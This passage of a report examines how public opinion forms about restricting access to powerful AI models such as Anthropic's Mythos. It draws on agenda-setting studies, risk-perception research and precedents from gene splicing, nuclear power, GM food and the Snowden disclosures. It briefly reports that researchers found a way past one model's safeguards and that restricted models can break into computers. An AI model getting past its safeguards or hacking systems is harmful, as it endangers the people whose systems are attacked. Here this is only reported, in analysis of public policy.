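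Much of the argument is about two separate issues, whether Mythos should have been restricted and who should make that decision. A critic can accept that selling Mythos to everyone in April would have been reckless and still object that Anthropic alone decided. Even people who praise the decision need not think that a company should always be the one to make it. The two sides disagree about whether a public body could have judged the model as quickly and competently. Critics can point out that the government already tests some models before release, while defenders can cite a government order in June against foreign nationals that also cut off American customers.

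### A mistake, a delegation or neither?

Ignoring an issue can be a sensible way to delegate it, as with aircraft certification. Passengers know somebody checks the aircraft, have reason to trust the result, and would hear about it if the system failed badly.

Hardly any of this holds for gated access. Many people don't know that anyone is making these decisions. The 15% in Anthropic's survey suggests that most people with an opinion about the companies don't trust them, and so does the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 74% said they had little or no trust in AI leaders. A failure might also stay hidden, because a hospital that suffers an attack can't easily show that access to Mythos would have prevented it. A few well-informed people may have considered all this and decided to leave it to the companies for now, but it would be wrong to assume that everyone else agrees with them.

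It's harder to say that the public is making a mistake. Marion isn't, at least by Downs's reasoning, since five hours of study would change only her own understanding. But millions of reasonable choices can add up to a bad result. Most voters say they want required review of advanced models, but if few of them pay attention, officials can settle on something else with companies without losing votes.

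Whether that result is bad depends on what an attentive public would ask for. It might get Congress to write clear criteria for access and give rejected applicants a right of appeal. It might instead demand that companies deny nearly everyone access to the strongest models, which would leave small hospitals without tools that their attackers may soon have anyway. In the polls, people favor a stronger role for government, but nobody has asked them which of these outcomes they would choose.

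Most people haven't made a decision about gated access, so their low attention is neither a mistake nor a choice to leave the matter to others. Neither the companies nor their critics can claim that most people support them.

Congress can look into the matter before the public takes an interest. The applicants whom Anthropic and OpenAI have rejected already know about gated access and can explain what they lost because of it. The two people in the hospital's IT department would make better witnesses than Marion if somebody tells them they can apply.

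## How do news coverage and warnings shape which AI risks people notice?

Almost nobody will ever see a restricted AI model break into a computer the way they see prices rise, so most of what the public knows about such models comes from journalists, the people they quote, and the companies. News coverage can change which problems people think are important, and warnings can change some of what people believe about AI. But researchers have not yet shown that warnings make people rank AI higher among their priorities.

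### What the news tells people to think about

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people consider important. It differs from persuasion because a newspaper can make a war the main thing its readers discuss without changing anyone's opinion of the war.

McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested whether news coverage influences which issues voters consider important. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who hadn't firmly decided how to vote and were presumably the most open to new information. They asked which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much space or airtime each issue got in the nine newspapers, magazines and television newscasts that supplied nearly all of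 the town's political news.

The two lists matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 between the emphasis of the major news stories and the voters' judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure slightly overstates the support for the theory, because the study grouped the main issues under only five headings, and with so few points one dominant issue can raise the correlation a lot. The match with individual outlets was often weaker, at 0.63 for the major stories on CBS. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were just following news about their favourite candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters who leaned towards a candidate agreed more closely with the news as a whole than with the news about that candidate.

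As McCombs and Shaw acknowledged, their correlations don't prove that the news caused the voters' priorities. Editors may have been covering what their readers already cared about. Or editors and readers may both have been reacting to the same events, since a family with a son in Vietnam didn't need a newspaper to make it worry about the war. McCombs and Shaw thought media influence was the most likely explanation, because few voters had any other way to follow national politics, and because earlier studies had found that journalists and readers disagree about what is newsworthy.

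For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to come to Yale University on six consecutive days. On the first day, the participants rated the importance of eight national problems. On the next four, they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news, but the researchers had spliced in older stories about one problem. On the last day, they rated the problems again.

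| Problem added to the news | Extra coverage over four days | Viewers | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak national defence (first experiment) | 4 stories, 18 minutes | 13 | 6th to 2nd |
| Weak national defence (second experiment) | 5 stories, 17 minutes | 15 | 6th to 4th |
| Pollution | 5 stories, 15 minutes | 14 | 5th to 2nd |
| Inflation | 8 stories, 21 minutes | 15 | No agenda-setting effect |

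Defence and pollution stayed at the same rank among people who hadn't seen the extra stories. The researchers chose the stories in the newscasts, so the viewers' interests can't have caused the coverage. Inflation got the most airtime, but its rating didn't change, probably because viewers had already rated it 18.5 out of 20 on average. The groups were very small, though, and the second questionnaire came only a day after the last newscast.

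Concern about AI has far more room to rise than concern about inflation had. But the New Haven viewers were rating problems from a list, so a similar effect for AI might show up in Pew's closed question and hardly at all in Gallup's open one.

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) describes a later experiment outside the laboratory. The researchers persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times. When just three outlets wrote about a topic, social media discussion of it rose by about 9% over a week. The Harvard Gazette reported a rise of more than 62%, but the underlying figure, 62.7%, is the whole week's increase as a share of one normal day's posts. A 9% rise is a lot for three small outlets, but people who post about politics aren't typical of the public,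 and posting about a subject is different from ranking it above the cost of living.

But Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, ran one such experiment with a major outlet and found that its influence was limited, as their title indicates.

### How a risk grows or fades as people pass it on

Agenda-setting research studies how news coverage affects its audience. It explains less about why some dangers get covered and others don't, or what happens after the public reacts. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader framework, the social amplification of risk, to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause an uproar while ones they consider serious get little attention. They compared news of a risk to a signal passing through a series of relay stations, each of which can strengthen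 or weaken it.

The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how the steps fit together. The process starts with an event. In this case, Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards. People and organisations then pass on the news, and each decides what to include and how to interpret it. The government treated the finding as a security concern, while Anthropic played it down. Next, those who receive the news respond. The government issued an order, and Anthropic switched the model off. Finally, the effects spread to people who had nothing to do with the event, such as customers around the world who lost a product they relied on. Soon afterwards the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, although it isn't clear that the Fable 5 episode led to this request.

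The public, meanwhile, barely reacted, at least on Gallup's measure. In the framework's vocabulary, officials amplified the risk and the public attenuated it.

The framework fits this case, but the case also shows why critics complain that it explains outcomes only after the fact. It would have fitted just as well if the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem had jumped to 10% in June. A theory compatible with both uproar and indifference can't be used to predict which AI incident will alarm people next. Critics also dislike the word "amplification" because it suggests that a risk has a true size and that a strong public reaction must be an exaggeration. That is hard to apply to Mythos, because people disagree about how large the risk is.

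The framework is more useful as a checklist of why information about gated access may not be getting public attention. Reporters may not cover it, readers may skip the stories, or they may read them and not be concerned. Each problem would need a different remedy. For example, encouraging readers to pay more attention wouldn't help if there were no stories to read.

### Which AI risks get into the news

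Several studies cited in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found a sharp increase in news coverage of AI. The best breakdown of its content is in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an AI model to identify the harms each one described. The model did well when they checked a sample of its classifications against their own.

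Only 12,385 of the articles, about 40%, described any harm, and those mentioned three on average. The table gives the share of these articles that covered each of the four most relevant kinds of harm. An article can count towards more than one kind.

| Kind of harm | US | UK | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 37% | 37% | 29% |
| Malicious use | 31% | 38% | 35% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 21% | 16% |
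| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 16% |

Most of the dangers that lead companies to restrict models count as malicious use, but that category also includes disinformation and targeted manipulation. American outlets gave it a smaller share than outlets in any of the other five countries. If the 40% figure holds for the United States, about one in eight American AI articles dealt with malicious use of any kind, and fewer dealt with hacking.

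The percentages for malicious use could easily give the false impression that both right-wing and left-wing American outlets were preparing their readers for Mythos. Right-wing outlets devoted the largest share of their coverage to malicious use, at 43%, but many of their examples were of governments or developers making AI "woke" or censoring conservatives. Left-wing outlets came second, at 36%, and worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. The researchers found very few stories on the left about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

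These patterns don't match public opinion very well. Hacking ranked first in the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026, much higher than it appears to rank in the news. One possible explanation is that coverage changed after April 2026, which the articles wouldn't show because they stop 18 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Another is that people have heard about stolen passwords and data breaches for decades and feared hackers without needing AI news.

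In the October poll, Democrats were more afraid of extinction than Republicans. This is the opposite of what would happen if people absorbed the risks that their own side's media emphasised. When outlets covered failures of AI safety, those on the right tended to write about catastrophe and loss of control, and those on the left about chatbots with weak guardrails. The comparison is loose, because the researchers gave examples of these stories rather than counting them, and right-wing outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles. It is still a reason to doubt that partisan coverage explains which risks each side fears.

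A bigger puzzle for agenda-setting is why the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem has stayed at 1% or less while AI coverage has grown so much. There are two plausible explanations, and they could both be right. People's priorities may depend on AI's share of the news rather than the number of stories, and in 2026 AI had to compete with a war and a jump in the cost of living. AI coverage is also spread across different harms. A story about layoffs may make readers more worried about the economy, and one about a data centre may make them more worried about their water supply, so the coverage could change their priorities without leading more of them to name technology. To find out, researchers would have to track both coverage and people's priorities month by month, and sort the stories by the harm they describe.

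### Do warnings change what people believe?

Warnings about catastrophe can change some beliefs, at least during an experiment. The catastrophe headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested raised people's ratings of how dangerous AI could be, with no consistent sign of distracting them from present harms. Participants saw only five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone consistent. The rise was clear on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers had corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, so the effect is probably real but not large.

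In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing everyday harms such as bias, rather than distracting them from those harms. The result was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

Longer reading can also change people's views of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that safety testing could prevent harm. The evidence that both views shifted was very strong, but that doesn't mean the shifts were large. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, even though this was closer to the subject of the articles. The study compared readers only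 with their own earlier answers, and they may have answered differently the second time because they guessed the purpose of the questions.

The wording of the articles mattered much less than their message. Hou and colleagues gave another 718 people neutral explanations of AI. Half the versions used human terms, such as how models "think and make decisions", and the others described the same things mechanically. On 12 of 13 measures the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions, and on the last it was inconclusive. Critics have long argued that human terms mislead the public about AI, and years of exposure to such terms could still have an effect that one sitting doesn't.

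At a public event at Harvard University in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He then answered counterarguments from the moderator, physicist Greg Kestin, and questions from the audience. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

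The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range as its value, so the median could rise by 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 went up and six went down.

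The audience was also self-selected. People who spend an evening on a talk about a book with that title are already interested, and many are probably half-convinced. Marion, the invented survey respondent, would not have attended. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the risk of extinction at 5%. Moving someone's estimate from 50% to 70% is very different from persuading someone who considers the whole idea science fiction.

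Audience members also chose whether to answer the follow-up survey, and 40 of the 129 people who had answered beforehand didn't. The talk may have bored or annoyed those 40. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would fall to about 4 points. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, although the survey was anonymous and the paper openly describes most of these limits.

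People who have already heard the arguments seem harder to persuade, so a more ordinary audience might raise its estimates more than the Harvard audience did. The 15 people there who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly gave AI experts readings on AI safety and found only a slight increase in concern, too weak to establish an effect. But even the newcomers at Harvard had chosen to attend, so 12 points isn't a safe estimate for people who hadn't.

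### Believing a warning and acting on it

A warning that changes people's beliefs may be a poor way to get them to act, which is what campaigners want. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

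Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to the dangerous capabilities that companies now restrict, had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. For jobs and children, stating the risk plainly worked better than telling people how many others agreed.

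The method forces people to choose, but it measures only how the messages compare with each other. It doesn't show whether the top-ranked message would get anyone to sign anything, or whether the bottom-ranked one is still better than no message. The paper also argues for a strategy, and two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. A replication by researchers who aren't planning a campaign would be useful.

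Trippenbach and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure of extinction messages. The one that fits the evidence better is that people engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, such as a chatbot harming their child. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero, even after prominent warnings about extinction, until stories about chatbots and teenage suicide appeared in August 2025. The other explanation, that people push away reminders of death, is hard to reconcile with experiments in which catastrophe headlines raised concern.

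Jobs may be a less promising issue than their first-place ranking suggests. People in the focus groups cared deeply about work but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Consistent with this, job losses from AI have drawn little organised opposition compared with data centres.

It isn't clear whether any of these effects last, because the Harvard audience answered the same evening and the people who read headlines or articles answered in the same session. None of these AI experiments reports whether a warning changes how high people rank AI among the country's problems, and none attributes the same warning to different sources to see which ones people believe.

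### When the warning comes from the company

The source of a claim matters particularly with restricted models, because outsiders usually can't try them. A reporter writing about Mythos has to rely on Anthropic, partners it gave access to, or the few government testers. Critics suspect that companies take advantage of this by calling a model "too dangerous to release" to suggest that it is astonishingly good.

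Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) argues that system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches, can be extremely effective advertising. They resemble the lists of side effects in drug advertisements, but companies publish them voluntarily. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out how people had prompted the model and intervened to help it. Public figures then repeated the story, and the public marvelled at what the model could do.

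In April 2026, soon after the Mythos announcement, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argued in a BBC article that such warnings also make people feel powerless. If a technology seems almost supernatural, the public may conclude that only the company that built it can keep everyone safe.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. But Altman has given similar warnings himself. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, he wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI also restricted a cyber model of its own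 a week after Anthropic did. Altman could still be right about Mythos, but his accusation is less persuasive because he sells a rival product.

Anthropic said in April that it was giving software makers time to prepare. In July 2025, before Mythos existed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had strongly denied a broader version of the charge, that he used AI's dangers to argue that only Anthropic should build AI. He did so during a public quarrel with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia (Fortune, 2025).

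The record since April is better evidence than denials. The early partners did find thousands of serious flaws, so the danger wasn't invented. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales, which is an expensive way to advertise, although it got the attention of the banks and software firms that might become its largest customers. The critics' strongest point, that a true warning can also be good for business, still holds. A company that profits from a warning has a reason to make it sound as impressive as possible, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4. The remedy would be to let outsiders check the claims and publish what they find, including how much help the model needed.

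It is hard to say whether the public believes these warnings. Most Americans see a high risk of AI hacking and far fewer trust AI companies, so people can evidently accept the danger without trusting the companies that warn about it. But they may have learned of the danger elsewhere, since many voters hadn't heard of Anthropic shortly before it announced Mythos. If the announcement was marketing, it was more likely aimed at corporate customers and investors than at people like Marion.

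There is a little evidence on Vallor's claim about powerlessness, and it is mixed. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who read articles about catastrophe lost confidence in safety testing, one of the few remedies on offer. But the articles weren't company announcements, and someone who stops believing in tests might demand stricter laws instead of giving up. In the survey by Li and colleagues, many participants wanted users and the public, as well as government and industry, to help deal with the risks of AI. They were thinking about chatbots that go wrong in ordinary use. Users can at least notice and report those mistakes, but people without access to Mythos can't do the same for it.

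## What changed public opinion about earlier technologies?

Experts have kept hazardous capabilities under their own control before, and the public has usually taken little interest. There have been a few exceptions: a city council took up gene splicing, two accidents weakened public support for nuclear power, European shoppers rejected genetically modified food, and a contractor's leaks exposed secret surveillance by the American government. Researchers trying to explain such cases have asked what makes a hazard frightening, what kind of event forces politicians to deal with it, and why people lose interest afterwards.

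### What makes a hazard alarming

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate hazards on scales such as how new each one was, how much control people had over it and whether they could think about it calmly. This method is called the psychometric paradigm. Most of the ratings fell into two groups, dread and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread when people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in whom it hurts. It scores high on unknown risk when it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. The more people dread a hazard, the riskier they think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it.

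Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) compared how different groups ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings roughly matched the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year. The students and League members estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths on the list in an ordinary year, but they worried about a year with a major accident.

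The same reasoning explains why a small accident can cause an uproar. People learn little about trains from a crash that kills dozens, but after a minor leak at a reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory, they may conclude that the people in charge don't understand their own technology and that something much worse is coming. Vivid events also distort people's sense of how common a danger is. In a study that Slovic described, students and League members judged how often people die from each of 41 causes. They tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimate deaths from less dramatic ones such as asthma.

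An AI model that can break into computers would probably score high as an unknown risk. It might score lower on dread, because hacking seldom kills anyone. The psychometric ratings measure something closer to concern than to salience. They can help identify which hazards could alarm the public once something draws attention to them, but not when that will happen.

### How an issue rises and fades

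Accidents often draw public attention. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He treats them as focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. That timing makes it hard for officials to settle the matter quietly.

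In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the Alaskan coast, and public anger ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) points out that the accident's effects were intangible, whereas anyone could see the oil, and that the two sides in the nuclear debate were already far apart. Interest groups also affect what an event leads to. Birkland found that they often try to expand or contain an issue after an event.

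Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described what tends to happen next. The economist, who had earlier explained why voters stay uninformed, argued that public interest in most domestic problems goes through an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event or series of events makes the public notice, and people feel confident that someone can solve the problem soon.
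3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers dislike smog, for example, but they like their cars.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and others get bored. By then a newer problem has usually reached the second stage.
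5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets occasional bursts of attention, and the agencies and laws from its peak often carry on.

Public interest can fade while the problem remains. Downs thought this was most likely for problems that directly hurt only a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and are not exciting to watch. Hacking fits this description fairly well, since it harms only a small share of people at any one time and there is little to film.

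Politicians may therefore have only a short time to act. Hogwood (1985) found that American government activity on an issue tends to peak while public concern is highest or just afterwards. What they create in that time can last, although Downs's example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, is mixed. The office ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty. Its successor closed in 1981, but Head Start, a preschool programme the office launched, is still running.

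Downs didn't say how long each stage of the cycle should last, which weakens the theory because almost any issue that has gained attention and then lost some of it will fit.

### Gene splicing: when scientists restricted themselves

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Its early history is the closest precedent for restricted access to AI, because the scientists who could make it were also the first to call it dangerous.

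An episode that began in 1972 closely resembled gated access. Other laboratories started asking Andrew Lewis, a scientist at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, for samples of a hybrid he had made from a monkey virus and a human one. Scientists customarily share such material once they have published their results. Lewis wanted to send it only to researchers who understood the danger and had laboratories that could contain it, and his institute's director agreed, according to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*.

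Around the same time, Paul Berg of Stanford University dropped a plan to put genes from that monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make human cells in a dish cancerous, and colleagues had urged him to stop. In July 1974, Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until they knew more.

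In February 1975, 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers met at Asilomar in California to discuss how research on recombinant DNA could resume. They agreed to match the strictness of containment to the risk of each experiment. They did not address whether anyone should do such research at all, or how to keep it out of weapons. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only the NIH's own staff and the researchers it funded.

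The public had mostly read about recombinant DNA research in newspapers, if at all, until Harvard University planned a special laboratory for it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a local weekly ran an exposé. The city council held two hearings, on 23 June and 7 July 1976, in front of overflow crowds. High-school students opened the first by singing "This Land is Your Land", according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows that Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning scientific abbreviations.

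The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous kinds of experiment, which it later extended by three months. It also asked for a citizens' board to study the question. The city manager decided against filling the board with supporters and opponents, according to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976). None of the nine members was a research scientist, according to *Current Opinion* (1976), from Science for the People, a group of radical scientists. The group wanted a much wider national halt and complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides.

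The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra local conditions. In February 1977, the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then unanimously adopted the board's recommendations (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Councillor Barbara Ackerman said that if scientists couldn't work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont". The council's ordinance (Cambridge City Council, 1977) required each institution to write a manual of its procedures, and the council set up a five-member committee to oversee the work.

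Nobody appears to have polled the public before and after the hearings, so we can't tell how much they changed opinion. The effect outside Cambridge was probably small. About ten years later, 39% of Americans in one survey hadn't heard of genetic engineering, and 80% either hadn't heard of it or felt too poorly informed to comment on regulation, according to The Scientist's *US Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*. The Office of Technology Assessment (1987), which advised Congress, found that only 24% both objected to meddling with nature and thought it would be better not to know how to alter cells.

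The alarm didn't last long. Scientists at further workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears wouldn't come true. By 1980 journalists were writing more about medical benefits, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

Accounts differ on whether the scientists' restraint reassured people. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0*, scientists earned the public's trust through their restraint and so avoided legislation. An account quoted by Slovic describes people first praising the scientists for their sense of responsibility and later vilifying them, as the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Both accounts could be true of different times or places. But the lack of a federal law is poor evidence of trust, because Peterson also attributes it to disagreements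 in Congress and lobbying by scientists who wanted the NIH to stay in charge.

The hearings show that one group of ordinary people, with a real choice and several months to think about it, accepted the research and asked for more oversight. Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. That overstates the debate's role, since Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway, but the local rules evidently didn't drive the industry away.

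### Nuclear power before and after the accidents

Opposition to nuclear power was strong in some places before either of its two most famous accidents. In November 1978, Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up their country's only nuclear power plant, which was already complete.

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and researchers haven't established that it killed anyone, but roughly 140,000 people temporarily left the area. This is the standard example of a small accident that people took as a sign of worse to come.

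American opposition to nuclear power rose quickly after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and then partly fell back, according to *The Impact of Nuclear Accidents on Attitudes Toward Nuclear Energy* (de Boer and Catsburg, 1988). Over the longer term, however, opposition grew. *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (Rosa and Dunlap, 1994) found that opponents of building more plants came to outnumber supporters in the early 1980s. Opposition to new plants didn't always extend to existing ones. In September 1980, 18 months after the accident, Maine voters decided by about 59% to 41% to keep their state's reactor open.

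The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, surveyed a small sample of people just before and just after the accident. Their dread of nuclear power rose, as Slovic's research would predict, but they also felt they knew more about it and rated its consequences as less severe. Perhaps the real accident was less terrible than the one they had imagined, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion.

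After Three Mile Island, American regulators tightened safety rules and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already caused most of the collapse in orders for new American reactors, though people often blame the accident. In Sweden, parliament promised after a 1980 referendum to close every reactor by 2010, but it later dropped the promise, and the country still uses nuclear power.

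After the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted heavily for the anti-nuclear side in a November 1987 referendum, and the country had shut its last reactors by 1990. The French had the same news, but their main parties supported nuclear power and the country kept building reactors. The accident alone can't explain the difference.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

Europeans didn't reject genetically modified (GM) food when it first appeared. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well.

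Several things then went wrong within three years. In March 1996 the British government, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, announced that cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably given some people a fatal brain disease. That autumn American soya began arriving with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers couldn't easily avoid the GM beans. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that a diet of GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society later judged his research flawed, but by then newspapers were attacking "Frankenstein food" and supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products.

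In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, support for GM food fell markedly between 1996 and 1999. It never fully recovered, and in the 2010 survey opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

BSE can't fully account for public opposition to genetic engineering, though it's a popular explanation because it taught people to distrust official assurances about food. Austria hadn't found a single case of BSE when 1.2 million people there, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in April 1997.

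The European Union approved no new GM crops or foods between October 1998 and May 2004. When approvals resumed, it required producers to label GM food and trace it through the supply chain. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban the growing of GM crops that the EU has approved, and more than half quickly did so.

Europeans' opposition to GM food didn't extend to all biotechnology. *Public Attitudes About Specific S&T-Related Issues* reports that they were about as favourable as Americans and Canadians to biotechnology in general and to its medical uses. In 2005, 71% of Americans supported products that involve biotechnology. Diabetics benefit from insulin made by modified bacteria, whereas European shoppers saw little benefit from GM soya.

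Shoppers also gave up almost nothing by refusing the product, because stores sold the ordinary version too. That may be why opposition lasted. Most shoppers never reached the third stage of Downs's cycle, when people find out what they would have to give up.

### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of secret documents about American surveillance. The first one published was a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over records of its customers' calls every day. Other documents described PRISM, a programme that collected foreigners' data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Until then, people couldn't object to this powerful government capability because almost nobody knew its full extent.

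In the days after the first reports about the NSA's surveillance, 56% of Americans told Pew that tracking the phone records of millions of people was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism, and 41% called it unacceptable. Opinion moved against the NSA as the stories continued. Approval of the government's collection of phone and internet data fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% in January 2014. The July poll was also the first in nearly a decade of Pew asking the question in which more people said that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties (47%) than said they hadn't gone far enough to protect the country (35%).

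The change didn't last. By December 2015, after the rise of the Islamic State group and the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 56% said the policies didn't go far enough and 28% said they went too far.

Party loyalty affected opinion of NSA surveillance as much as any principle did. In 2006, under President Bush, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats found an NSA surveillance programme acceptable. In June 2013, under President Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats found a similar programme acceptable.

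Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records in June 2015. The part of the Patriot Act that the government had relied on was due to expire that month, so Congress had to vote on the issue whether or not voters were still interested. The law behind PRISM, another NSA programme, wasn't due to expire until the end of 2017, and Congress renewed it in January 2018, when far fewer people were paying attention. The expiry dates probably helped determine which programme survived, though PRISM was also officially aimed at foreigners and its defenders could point to better results.

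Restricted AI models aren't secret in the same way, since Anthropic itself announced Mythos Preview. A leak could still reveal something new, such as how a government used a model.

### Who moved opinion on climate change?

The four cases differed in so many ways that they are hard to compare. With climate change, researchers could follow one issue over many years and test several explanations at once. According to The Journalist's Resource, the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010. Scientific opinion hardly changed in that time.

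*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of public concern from 2002 to 2010. The paper compared this measure with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, advocacy, the state of the economy and elite cues, which are signals from politicians and other prominent people about what to think.

Cues from political elites and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public opinion. Media coverage mattered too, but it largely resulted from what politicians were saying and how the economy was doing. Agenda-setting experiments can't detect this because the experimenters choose which news people see. A newspaper that seems to be leading public opinion may be reporting an argument between politicians.

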